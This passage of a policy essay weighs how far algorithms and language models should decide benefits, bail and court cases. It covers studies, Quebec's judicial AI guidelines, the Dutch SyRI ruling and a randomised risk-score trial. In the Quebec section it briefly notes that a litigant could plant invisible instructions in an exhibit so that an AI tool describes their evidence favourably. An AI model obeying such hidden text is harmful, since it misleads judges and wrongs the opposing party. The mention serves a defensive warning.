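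Publication would let outsiders challenge the test. A claimants' group might point out that some people in the closed files had their benefits wrongly suspended and never appealed, so the agency's "correct" outcomes included old mistakes. If the agency had no answer, the legislature could refuse approval or ask for a new test.

### Delay

While a tool awaits approval, claimants remain subject to the present system's errors. If the agency handles 40,000 such cases a year in the same proportions, the improved version of the tool would prevent 600 wrongful suspensions annually, so a year of hearings would allow 600 people to lose their payments wrongly. The original version, adopted without a test, would have added 800 wrongful suspensions a year. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how often proposed tools are worse than the process they replace, which Green does not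 estimate.

He answers that rejecting an algorithm does not mean leaving things as they are, because an agency can make other reforms. It could hire more caseworkers or simplify its forms. That is a fair reply if the agency has the money and the will, but it doesn't help a claimant whose agency has neither.

Public procedure can also grow far beyond its original purpose. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of an American air pollution standard that took three years to change one number and drew 700,000 comments. A benefits tool would rarely attract that much attention, but federal agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI in their latest inventory, and even modest reviews would add up. Caputo proposes a standing file on each system that records its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited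 their systems, and one evaluation could support many decisions. An update would require a new public process only if it effectively changed the rule the system applies. This requirement also fills a gap in Green's scheme, since a supplier can replace the model soon after the public has approved it.

### Paperwork without scrutiny

An agency might treat the report as a formality. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) criticises nominal human review because it "satisfies the form of accountability without its substance", and a written justification can do the same. Green would guard against this by letting someone outside the agency refuse approval and by requiring the agency to supply test results instead of assurances. Both safeguards depend on politicians taking an interest. *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work*, which examined council and committee meetings in a large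 Dutch city from 2016 to 2023, found that the council rarely discussed data-driven welfare tools.

Amsterdam gave its own tool much more attention. Smart Check helped staff choose which welfare applications to investigate, and a citizen council advised on its design, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists three impact assessments for it. The city also spent heavily on following best practice, as the Pulitzer Center reports, but its pilot on live applications showed that the tool was still neither fair nor effective. Councillors asked for an extra technical session on the results and in April 2024 agreed with the responsible alderman's decision to end the project.

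This is encouraging for public review, because officials disclosed a bad result and elected politicians examined it. But the assessments had not stopped the tool from reaching real applicants. Under Green's proposal, tests with staff would have come before the pilot, though they might have missed a fault that appeared only in live cases.

### Whether case review still has a place

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree that lawmakers often add a human reviewer carelessly, and that audits or design standards sometimes work better. But they point out that reviewers can do more than catch errors. A reviewer may also explain a decision, treat the claimant with respect, or slow down a system that would otherwise do harm too quickly. An agency that tested its caseworkers only on error rates could remove the one person a claimant can talk to. Crootof and colleagues want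 lawmakers to state which role the reviewer should fill and then provide what that role requires.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining review of a system's overall performance with case-by-case approval where the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable, because overall review detects harm to individuals late. For example, the legislature might approve the suspension tool, but a caseworker would still phone every family with no other income before stopping its payments. Green's proposal would allow this if the agency first showed that the phone calls prevent wrongful suspensions.

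## The view that accurate AI should decide more, with people auditing and hearing appeals

Some lawyers and economists think requiring a human decision-maker can hurt people. If software would wrongly jail or deny benefits to fewer people than officials do, insisting that officials decide leads to more of these mistakes. Supporters of this view would let accurate systems make more decisions, with people auditing the results and hearing appeals.

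The error rate in SNAP denials shows that human decisions could be much better. Courts are also short of time. In Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Paul Grimm, a US federal judge for 25 years, recalls working seven days a week for many of those years and still wishing he had been better prepared.

### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq tests the idea of such a right with examples including Flint, Michigan, which used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and let people choose where to look instead, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

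Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision. Machines might be less accurate across the whole population. People might lose the chance to take part and give their reasons. A machine might not treat them as individuals or reason properly about their cases. Or automation might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right.

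For example, an official can cut off a claimant's benefits without a hearing, as happened to Eldridge, while an automated system can let the claimant correct the facts before it decides. If participation is what matters, the law can require it directly. A 2022 study that Feiner describes is consistent with this. Participants thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but also thought it was fairer to speak to an AI judge than to have no chance to speak.

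Huq thinks machine decisions are feasible only where there are many similar cases and enough past data to make good predictions. That includes welfare, bail and sentencing but excludes many matters that now go to trial. He also thinks machines should not decide where there is nothing suitable to predict or where the decision involves a moral judgment. Including sentencing is hard to reconcile with this last limit, because a judge also has to decide what punishment an offender deserves.

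Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if the outcome it predicts happens to about 10 percent of the people to whom it gives a 10 percent risk. Huq's version also covers due process, privacy and equality. Even the statistical part would be hard to enforce today, because very few validation studies of crime-risk tools measure calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

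Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a correct answer in any one case. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one official took the trouble to investigate. Under Huq's proposal, someone would still have to investigate cases like hers.

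### New York's bail judges against a model

Bail is a good test of this view because the judge must predict something that either happens or doesn't. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past cases and tested whether it could have made better bail decisions than the judges.

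The comparison is difficult because the judges' own decisions determined which outcomes the data include. The records show whether released defendants came back to court, but not whether jailed defendants would have. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Released defendants may be a poor guide to jailed ones even when their records match, because a judge may have jailed someone over a fact missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

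Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so the two groups of defendants should be similar. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can take the lenient judges' 90 releases, whose outcomes they know, and let the model jail the ten it rates riskiest, which leaves 80 people released in each group. If 12 of the strict judges' 80 missed court but only nine of the model's 80 did, the model chose better while jailing the same number.

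This method can test only whether the model picks the right people to jail from among those lenient judges released. To simulate freeing people judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, and the estimate could be wrong if the judges saw something important that the data didn't record.

In the main simulation, the model could reduce "crime", meaning missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could let up to 41.9 percent of the people jailed wait for trial at home with no overall increase in missed court dates.

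Judges have information that a model lacks, which can make their decisions better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts missing from the data, such as signs of remorse, from noise, such as a judge's tiredness or a defendant's manner. In the working-paper version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that a key problem was judges treating noise as useful information. They also found similar gains in national data.

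Some of the judges' apparent mistakes could reflect different priorities. A judge who jails many low-risk defendants may just be strict. But strictness alone can't explain releasing people from a high-risk group while jailing people from a safer one. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test for choices that can't be explained by any consistent priorities of the kinds he allows, and applied it to New York bail cases. He estimates that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. That doesn't show that most judges do, so it better supports giving a model more say where judges' mistakes are clear than replacing all judges.

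### Language models as judges

A bail model predicts one outcome from a short list of facts. Eric Posner, also a Chicago law professor, and the researcher Shivam Saran tested whether a language model could decide a legal dispute by repeating two experiments that other scholars had run on US federal judges.

The first case in Posner and Saran (2026), *Judge AI*, was an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The original experimenters, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, varied whether the precedent supported upholding or overturning the conviction, and whether the defendant had expressed regret and worked for reconciliation or had mocked the tribunal and shown no remorse. Thirty-one federal judges and 91 law students had decided the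 case, and Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

GPT-4o and the students tended to follow precedent and were not noticeably influenced by sympathy, while the judges did the reverse. The difference was greatest when precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. In that situation, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about nine in ten students and four in ten judges. About a tenth of the judges gave reasons that contradicted their own decisions, which GPT-4o never did, though the judges had only an hour.

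GPT-4o worked from summaries because the trial judgment and precedent were too long for it. When Posner and Saran gave newer models the full documents, sympathy affected the results in four of eight tests. In one of those four, the model was more likely to uphold the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. The broader pattern was more consistent, with most of the models still deciding more like students than like judges.

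War crimes appeals are rare, so the second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. In Posner and Saran (2026), *Silicon Formalism*, a woman badly injured in a car crash is owed $750,000 for pain and similar losses. Kansas law would cap that sum at $250,000, but Nebraska law would not. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. The experiment varied three things:

- The court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took the latter to mean the state where both parties lived.
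- The accident happened in Kansas while both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic party.

Daniel Klerman and Spamann had put this case to 61 federal judges, who followed the law 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, followed it 50 percent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or any of the models. But the judges seemed to dislike the cap, since they applied it in 31 percent of their cases when the law required it in 46 percent.

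GPT-5 was consistent across 200 runs of this problem, but that is more like asking one judge the same question 200 times than asking 200 judges. If the model misapplied some other rule, it could repeat that mistake in every court that used it.

### Whether strict rule-following is good judging

A formalist judge applies the rules whatever the result, while a realist accepts that judges also respond to policy, morality and the people in front of them. A formalist would see GPT-5's perfect score as strong evidence in its favour. On this view, people in the same position should get the same answer, and elected legislators should decide what the rules are for. Posner and Saran note that the bail model outperformed New York judges partly because many of them considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, although the statute limited them to flight risk.

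Realists reply that legislators can't foresee every case, and that judges who depart from a rule can prevent absurd or cruel results. The Kansas cap is a good example. The Kansas Supreme Court struck it down as unconstitutional in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018. The judges in the experiment who avoided the cap may have sensed a real injustice, while GPT-5, given the same materials, applied it whenever the law at the time required.

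The Kansas court, however, announced what it was doing and explained why. Most of the judges' opinions in the experiment did not mention how the cap would affect the injured woman, and a litigant can't challenge a judge's real reason if it doesn't appear in the ruling.

Some of the judges' errors may also have been reasonable readings of the law. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's vague standard always points to the state where the parties live. This explanation is less plausible for Wyoming's rule. When the accident happened in Kansas and the injured woman was the sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges applied Kansas law, as the rule required, though few judges saw this version.

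Posner and Saran themselves lean towards the realist reading. They argue that if GPT-4o is a better judge than the professionals because it follows precedent, then law students must be better judges too, which few people would accept. The comparison doesn't settle much, because students could be more careful with precedent and still be worse at assessing witnesses or running a trial, and the experiment tested neither skill.

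They suggest that AI might resolve low-stakes disputes in which the rules can be applied mechanically and the public accepts that approach, with human judges reviewing the results much as courts now review decisions by government agencies. Many benefit decisions about income limits would qualify, but a dispute over whether someone had "good cause" to leave a job often would not.

### Arbitration with an AI-drafted award

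The American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to the courts, already uses AI to propose rulings. Its AI Arbitrator handles construction disputes that depend only on documents, and both sides must agree to use it. As Feiner describes the process, the system uses OpenAI's models to summarise each side's claims, set out a timeline and list the issues. Both parties can then say what it got wrong or left out. A human arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments, checks or edits each issue, and comments on the system's analysis. The system then drafts an award with reasons, which the arbitrator can change before signing.

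The association says such cases usually take 60 to 75 days. It projects that the tool will reduce this to 30 to 45 days and save at least 35 percent of the cost. It also says human arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with one another as with the AI. This is some reassurance that the drafts aren't unusual, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because arbitrators can agree on a wrong decision.

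This is still per-case human review, since a person signs every award, but it usefully adds a check of the summary by the parties before anyone relies on it. A contractor will notice if the timeline omits a payment, whereas an arbitrator who starts from that timeline might not. Benefits agencies could let claimants check summaries too, though many claimants would need help.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who leads the association, wouldn't extend the idea to every dispute. She thinks criminal cases and cases citizens bring against the government should always go to a public court. That would exclude bail, sentencing and most court challenges to benefit decisions.

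Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, discusses the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (4 December 2026). In an earlier companion piece, which Willison (2026) quotes in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, he objects to shaming ordinary people for using AI when powerful people have staff to write for them. Judges already sign text written by their law clerks, so the comparison makes it harder to condemn an AI draft merely because a judge didn't write it. It offers less support for letting AI choose the outcome, since a judge who uses a clerk is still supposed to make the decision.

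### From simulation to courtroom

The gains in the bail study depend on courts following the model's recommendations. In practice, judges often override risk scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Supporters of automation can argue that the model should therefore decide, because judges are ignoring good advice. But in one randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge made. That score was a simple points system, and a better model might have done better, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods.

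Improvement is harder to define for tasks other than prediction. Lawfare reports that the best model now scores nearly 89 percent on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, and that contract law professors in a blinded study preferred AI answers to those of their peers. Such tests help with questions that have an agreed answer, but reasonable judges can disagree about whether a parent is fit or a punishment is fair.

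According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that any claim that AI improves judging assumes some ideal of a good judge. Her own ideal includes human virtues as well as knowledge of the law, so an AI that followed rules perfectly would meet only part of it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on facts that can be expressed as numbers, which changes the nature of the decision. Both objections are weaker when a legal rule depends on a number. For example, whether a household earned more than $2,000 last month has a right answer that an auditor can check.

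### Whether appeals can carry the weight

If people no longer review each decision, what happens after a mistake matters more. Many people who are wrongly refused never appeal. Huq argues in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that appeals can also increase the total number of errors. He imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved and persuading fallible officials to raise them.

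The same could happen with benefits. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 claims and 500 of the refusals are wrong. A thousand people appeal, 200 of them wrongly refused and 800 rightly refused. Hearing officers correct 180 of the 200 mistakes but also wrongly grant benefits to 200 of the other 800. The appeals raise the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 520.

That total treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A wrongful payment costs the state money, but a family wrongly denied benefits may lose its home, so the appeals could still be worthwhile. But 320 people remain wrongly refused, and most never reached a hearing.

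Huq concludes that review has to cover the system's overall performance and how it could improve, as well as individual complaints. Random audits are one way to find errors in the cases of people who don't appeal. An appeal can also reveal a fault that affects other claims. If a hearing officer finds that the system misread one kind of pay slip, the agency can search for every claim with that kind of slip and reopen those too. This works only if the officer notices the misreading instead of deferring to the system's account of the claim.

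## The view that AI should have no part in judging people

Some judges and human rights groups think AI should have no part in judging people, even if it became more accurate and appeals became stronger. They accept it for booking courtrooms or correcting spelling, but not for reasoning about a litigant's case or picking out benefit claimants as likely cheats. They think neither use becomes acceptable because a human signs the final decision.

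### What a litigant is owed

A court can take away someone's child, home or freedom. On this view, whoever does that must be able to understand what the loss means. A judge has a home and perhaps a family, and could one day be a defendant. A program has nothing to lose and can't be held to account. *The role of humans* (Butler, 2025) quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, who similarly describes decisions about custody, eviction and jail as demanding empathy and experience. He was arguing for keeping people involved in court work, which is a more modest claim than that AI should have no part in judging.

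Test scores can't refute this argument. If GPT-5 applied the law correctly in every case, the litigant would get the right result but wouldn't have been judged by someone who could understand it. Like Smuha's objection, the argument has less force when a case turns on a number. Human judges also fall short of the ideal. A judge who approves 60 uncontested evictions in a morning probably gives little thought to any of the tenants. Supporters of the argument can reply that this judge neglected a duty that a program could never fulfill.

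A second argument concerns judicial independence, which normally means that ministers and powerful litigants can't tell a judge what to decide. A private company's choices in training a model can also steer a judge's reasoning through an AI draft, and neither party has had a chance to challenge those choices. Law clerks influence judges out of sight too, but a clerk works for one judge, while a company can change its model for every court at once. The *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities* of Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, require the judge who examined a case to decide it. In April 2026, the province's Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award that relied on non-existent authorities. The court held that an arbitrator can't delegate the power to decide, according to The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses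 major risks*.

### Quebec's guidelines for judges

On 4 September 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts announced joint guidelines on generative AI, the kind that produces text. The full document, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, describes judging as an exclusively human act. It lists a few tasks for which judges may cautiously consider AI:

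- correcting, revising, rephrasing or translating text they have already written, except draft judgments;
- administrative work unrelated to judicial reasoning;
- building a chronology from facts the judge has already identified;
- summarising testimony or a document in strictly descriptive terms;
- finding information in a specified document, as opposed to searching the open web.

Judges should not use AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or draft any part of the reasons. They also should not use it to look for outside information that could affect the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate that information.

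Even the permitted uses have strict conditions. The judge must check everything the tool produces against the source, and must not give it confidential or identifiable data, draft judgments or notes on a pending case. An optional checklist attached to the guidelines warns that very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside those categories. The permission to summarise testimony is therefore much narrower than it first appears. Judges must also take care with documents from the parties, which can contain hidden instructions. A litigant could add invisible text to an exhibit, instructing the tool to describe their evidence favourably.

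This is stricter than the position in England and Wales, which focuses on judges approving what AI produces. But the Quebec guidelines are recommendations, and some of their caution is provisional because the courts had no approved, secure tool when they wrote them. The courts plan to revise the guidelines as that changes. The rule against delegating a decision, however, applies no matter how sophisticated the system is. Canada's Federal Court has kept more discretion, promising only that it won't use generative AI to decide cases or write judgments without consulting the public, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

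### The Dutch ruling against SyRI

In benefits work, this view is mainly directed at fraud-detection software. One such system, the Dutch government's SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), was written into law in 2014. Public bodies such as a city council, a benefits agency and the tax authority could ask the social affairs minister to run a joint project. A data bureau linked their files under pseudonyms and compared them with a risk model. Each warning sign added points to a person's score, and anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential hit. One sign was that two people registered at different addresses seemed to be living together. Analysts at a government inspectorate then checked the hits and issued a "risk report" on anyone they thought worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and the law didn't require officials to tell the person about it.

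Civil rights groups sued, with support from a trade union federation. The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The state had refused to disclose the model even to the judges, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the court couldn't verify how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated. Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would make biased links based on low social status or an immigrant background. Analysts checked for false positives, but this didn't solve the problem because nobody outside could see how they made the final selection. The judges also found it hard to think of any personal data that SyRI could not use.

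The ruling gives less support to a ban than its result suggests. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and held that risk profiles do not in themselves breach Article 8. A government could try again with a system that publishes its warning signs, uses less data and has each project independently reviewed. South Africa's High Court has since found automated vetting of relief grant applicants unconstitutional, but the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

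### The case for banning fraud profiling

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on states to adopt the ban that the Dutch court did not impose. The ban would cover systems that estimate how likely benefit claimants are to break the rules, whether those systems learn from data or follow fixed rules, and even if a person makes the final decision. It would also cover software that determines eligibility by profiling people, and scores that predict reoffending. Agencies could probably still act on a payroll record that contradicts a claimant's declared income, because Amnesty defines profiling as relying mainly on group statistics rather than on behaviour that concretely indicates fraud.

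Amnesty argues that agencies have no reliable record of who committed fraud. Models often learn from cases in which claimants made honest mistakes, so they may give high scores to people who struggle with forms. Past investigations distort the records further. For example, if two districts each have 10,000 claimants and a 2 percent rate of violations, and investigators check 1,000 people in the first and 100 in the second, they will find about 20 violations in the first and two in the second. A model trained on data that counts everyone unchecked as honest would rate the first district ten times as risky.

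Amnesty also argues that selection does harm before any caseworker reviews the file. If an agency investigates people with high healthcare costs, it treats those with chronic illnesses as suspects because of something that doesn't cause fraud. A caseworker who later clears them can stop a wrongful penalty but can't undo the investigation. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the British benefits department's own analyses found consistent bias by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in a model that scores almost a million requests for advance payments a year.

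Amnesty suggests simplifying procedures to reduce honest mistakes and checking claims at random to avoid singling out any group. But random checks can be much less efficient. The invented fraud model described earlier flagged 135 of 1,000 claims and caught 40 of the 50 fraudulent ones. With 135 random checks, the agency would expect to catch about seven. To catch 40, it would have to check about 800 claims, which would mean investigating about 760 honest people instead of 95.

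Amnesty would reply that real models perform badly, and that a higher detection rate can't justify putting certain groups under suspicion. The first claim needs evidence about the particular model. The second is a moral claim, and its force depends partly on what an investigation involves. If an investigation is only a short phone call, checking 760 honest people at random may be fairer than repeatedly checking the same 95. But if payments are frozen during an investigation, random checks would seriously harm many more people.

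An agency could also use similar tools to help claimants. United Nations University recommends looking for people whom an agency has wrongly excluded. Gilman (2026), who cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of harm, wants to replace automated suspicion with a "support-first model" of welfare. If a tool wrongly flags someone as missing out on benefits, the main downside is an unnecessary offer of help.

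### Sorting tasks by variety and threat to rights

A ban also needs a way to separate judging people from ordinary office work. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposes a matrix that sorts tasks by whether they are routine or vary from case to case, and by whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights.

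| | An error could interfere with rights | An error probably wouldn't, or officials could usually reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Varied task | AI is unjustifiable. Errors may be frequent, and correcting them could cancel the time saved. | AI may be suitable for testing or improving a system, but errors could inconvenience the public. |
| Routine task | AI may work well but still be unsuitable. | AI is suitable. |

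Deciding whether a claimant had good cause to leave a job would fall in the top left, and sending appointment reminders would fall in the bottom right. Mackenzie-Gray Scott finds the bottom-left group, such as checking earnings against a limit, the most complex. Better software could make human review of these checks worse, because reviewers who rarely see mistakes may stop expecting them and miss the one that stops a family's payments.

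The matrix is useful for showing that some routine tasks are unsafe to automate. It is less useful for predicting which tasks could threaten rights, as the portal that lost Medicaid documents showed. The claim that AI handles varied tasks badly is also weaker for language models than for older software. But opponents of AI judging would keep AI out of the tasks in the top-left group even if its error rate fell.

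### Three uses near the line

The Quebec guidelines draw a finer distinction between descriptive and normative selection. Descriptive selection means reporting what someone said or wrote, in what order, in a way the judge can check. Normative selection means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do that. The two can be hard to separate, as three ordinary uses show.

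If a tenant testifies for two hours and mentions only once that the landlord's agent let her pay late, an AI summary may leave this out. Descriptive summaries are allowed, but omitting this fact in effect treats it as irrelevant, which is normative selection. Any summary much shorter than the testimony involves such choices. As with the chronologies in the English pilots, the judge can find the omission only by rechecking the original, and according to the guidelines, checking can cancel the time saved. A summary can help a judge find a passage again, but under these rules it can't replace listening to the witness.

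A translation can shift meaning. In French, "il a dû partir" can mean that a man had to leave or that he must have left. In a dispute over whether he was forced out of his job, choosing between those meanings means interpreting a contested fact. The guidelines list translating the judge's own text as a permitted use, but not translating a witness's words. This distinction is sensible because a judge who reads both languages knows what she meant and can spot a change. Excluding draft judgments also keeps AI away from the text where a small shift in meaning could do the most damage.

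Asking an AI tool to find every mention of "good faith" in one judgment is descriptive, but asking it to rank 50 judgments by how well they fit the present case is normative, because the tool's ranking determines what counts as relevant. A judge with little time may read only the first five. Ordinary legal databases also rank their results and could influence the judge in much the same way, but the guidelines cover only generative AI. To be consistent, the courts would have to restrict relevance rankings of every kind or accept that judges can manage this influence by reading further down the list.

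### Whether bans drive AI use out of sight

Judges can easily use a chatbot without telling anyone. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) noted that some judges had already adopted AI tools and that others might be using generative AI without realising it, since companies build it into ordinary software. Law clerks may use it too, but in Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts reported having rules for them. A judge who secretly pastes a file into a personal account may expose confidential information, and the parties can't challenge a summary they don't know exists. Quebec's guidelines do little to prevent this. Under their checklist, judges consider whether a use would survive "hypothetical disclosure", but they have no duty to disclose it.

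Supporters of this view can reply that rules are worth having even when some people break them in private. With a clear rule, honest judges know where to stop, and litigants have grounds to complain if misuse comes to light. Courts can also reduce the temptation to break the rule by providing a secure tool. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) reports that the court approved a pilot for some 20 judges in 2025. But the pilot covered help with draft judgments as well as research and translation, so it brought AI closer to the reasoning that supporters want to protect. A court that wants to keep AI out of its reasoning would need to offer a narrower tool and require judges to record when they use it.

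A ban on fraud profiling is harder to break in secret, because an agency usually needs contracts, linked databases and legal authority to score a whole population. Even so, the public can know a system exists without knowing what it does, as in the SyRI case.

### Backlogs and human error

The other objection is that keeping AI out leaves slow and mistaken human decisions in place. Butler notes that many courts have fewer staff while caseloads hold steady or rise. Banning scoring software in benefits agencies would not stop caseworkers from investigating people on a hunch, possibly with the same prejudices as the software and no record of why they chose someone.

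Supporters answer that AI could still do most of the work around a decision, including scheduling and routine letters. Governments can also hire staff and simplify rules. Random checks would deal with both prejudiced hunches and biased software, provided agencies used them in place of both. Supporters accept that people will sometimes make more errors than a machine. They think this is worth tolerating so that people are judged by someone who can answer for the decision, much as societies accept the cost of giving defendants a trial.

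This reply is more convincing for a criminal trial than for a claimant waiting on a simple calculation. It is also weaker when cases are delayed, because a defendant who sits in jail for months before a hearing has not yet received a judgment from anyone. If a court bans AI from reasoning but doesn't pay for enough judges, some litigants will settle, plead guilty or give up before a judge hears them.

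## Whether people improve on risk scores

Three of the four views depend partly on what officials do when software gives them a score. Those who want a person to decide every case expect officials to correct some of the software's mistakes. Green expects them to miss too many, and supporters of automation expect them to overrule good advice. Researchers have tested these expectations repeatedly in criminal courts but rarely in benefits offices.

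### A good prediction and a better decision

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether a score predicts well, whether it predicts better than a person, and whether a person who sees the score decides better than one who doesn't. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the next is no.

Risk scores predict outcomes only moderately well. The larger studies of sentencing tools gave results between 0.57 and 0.75 on the scale described earlier, where random guessing gives 0.5. Most studies count a new arrest or conviction as a failure, so the results partly reflect where police look for crime. Measuring missed court dates instead avoids this problem, because they don't depend on policing.

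A score can predict fairly well and still do worse than a judge, who may hear facts that the score ignores. The evidence is mixed. In laboratory studies, members of the public sometimes matched the software and sometimes did worse. They did best when the researchers told them after each prediction whether it was right, feedback that judges don't get at bail hearings. Judges may also use less of the available information than they think. In one experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described how three-quarters of the judges decided.

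A risk score that is more accurate than a judge may still do little to improve the judge's decisions. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases alone and gets 30 wrong, while the score would get 25 wrong. They disagree about 25 cases, of which the score is right in 15 and the judge in ten. After seeing the score, the judge changes her mind in five of the 25. Her errors fall to 25 if the score was right in all five, but rise to 35 if she was. A judge who always knew which of the two to trust would make only 15 errors, in the cases where both are wrong.

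*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

Most research on real courts compares the years before and after a court adopted a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 such studies that found small reductions in both jailing and reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and other reforms could have produced the same changes.

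Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, combined with a local formula that turned it into a recommendation. At a person's first hearing, a court commissioner, whom the studies call a judge, chose between release on a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return, and release on cash bail, which requires a deposit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge the score only if the last digit was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the person's job, family or record.

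The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases enrolled. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) counted how often the judge and the recommendation agreed:

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
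|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Judge was more lenient | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge was harsher | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Judge gave a signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |

Showing judges the risk score raised their agreement with its recommendation by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the score followed it 70 percent of the time, but the table shows that judges who hadn't seen it agreed with its recommendation roughly as often. Judges will often reach the same answer as a formula that uses the same criminal record. Seeing the score didn't make judges more lenient or harsher overall. They gave signature bonds to three-quarters of people either way, though the score slightly changed who got them.

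To find out whether those changes helped, the researchers had to deal with the selective-labels problem that also complicated the New York bail study. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But the judge saw the score in randomly chosen cases, so the cases with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people when shown the score, the judge must be imposing unnecessary cash bail less often. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the two groups without knowing how often it occurred in either.

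In Imai and colleagues' preliminary data, 52.4 percent of people received a signature bond and committed no recorded new crime when the score was hidden, compared with 53.1 percent when it was shown. The share who received a signature bond and did commit a new crime was 22.4 percent with the score hidden and 21.3 percent with it shown. Both results were slightly better with the score shown, but chance could easily explain the differences. Ben-Michael and colleagues, working with updated data, also found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or separately by sex and race. A trial of this size could still miss a real improvement of a percentage point or two.

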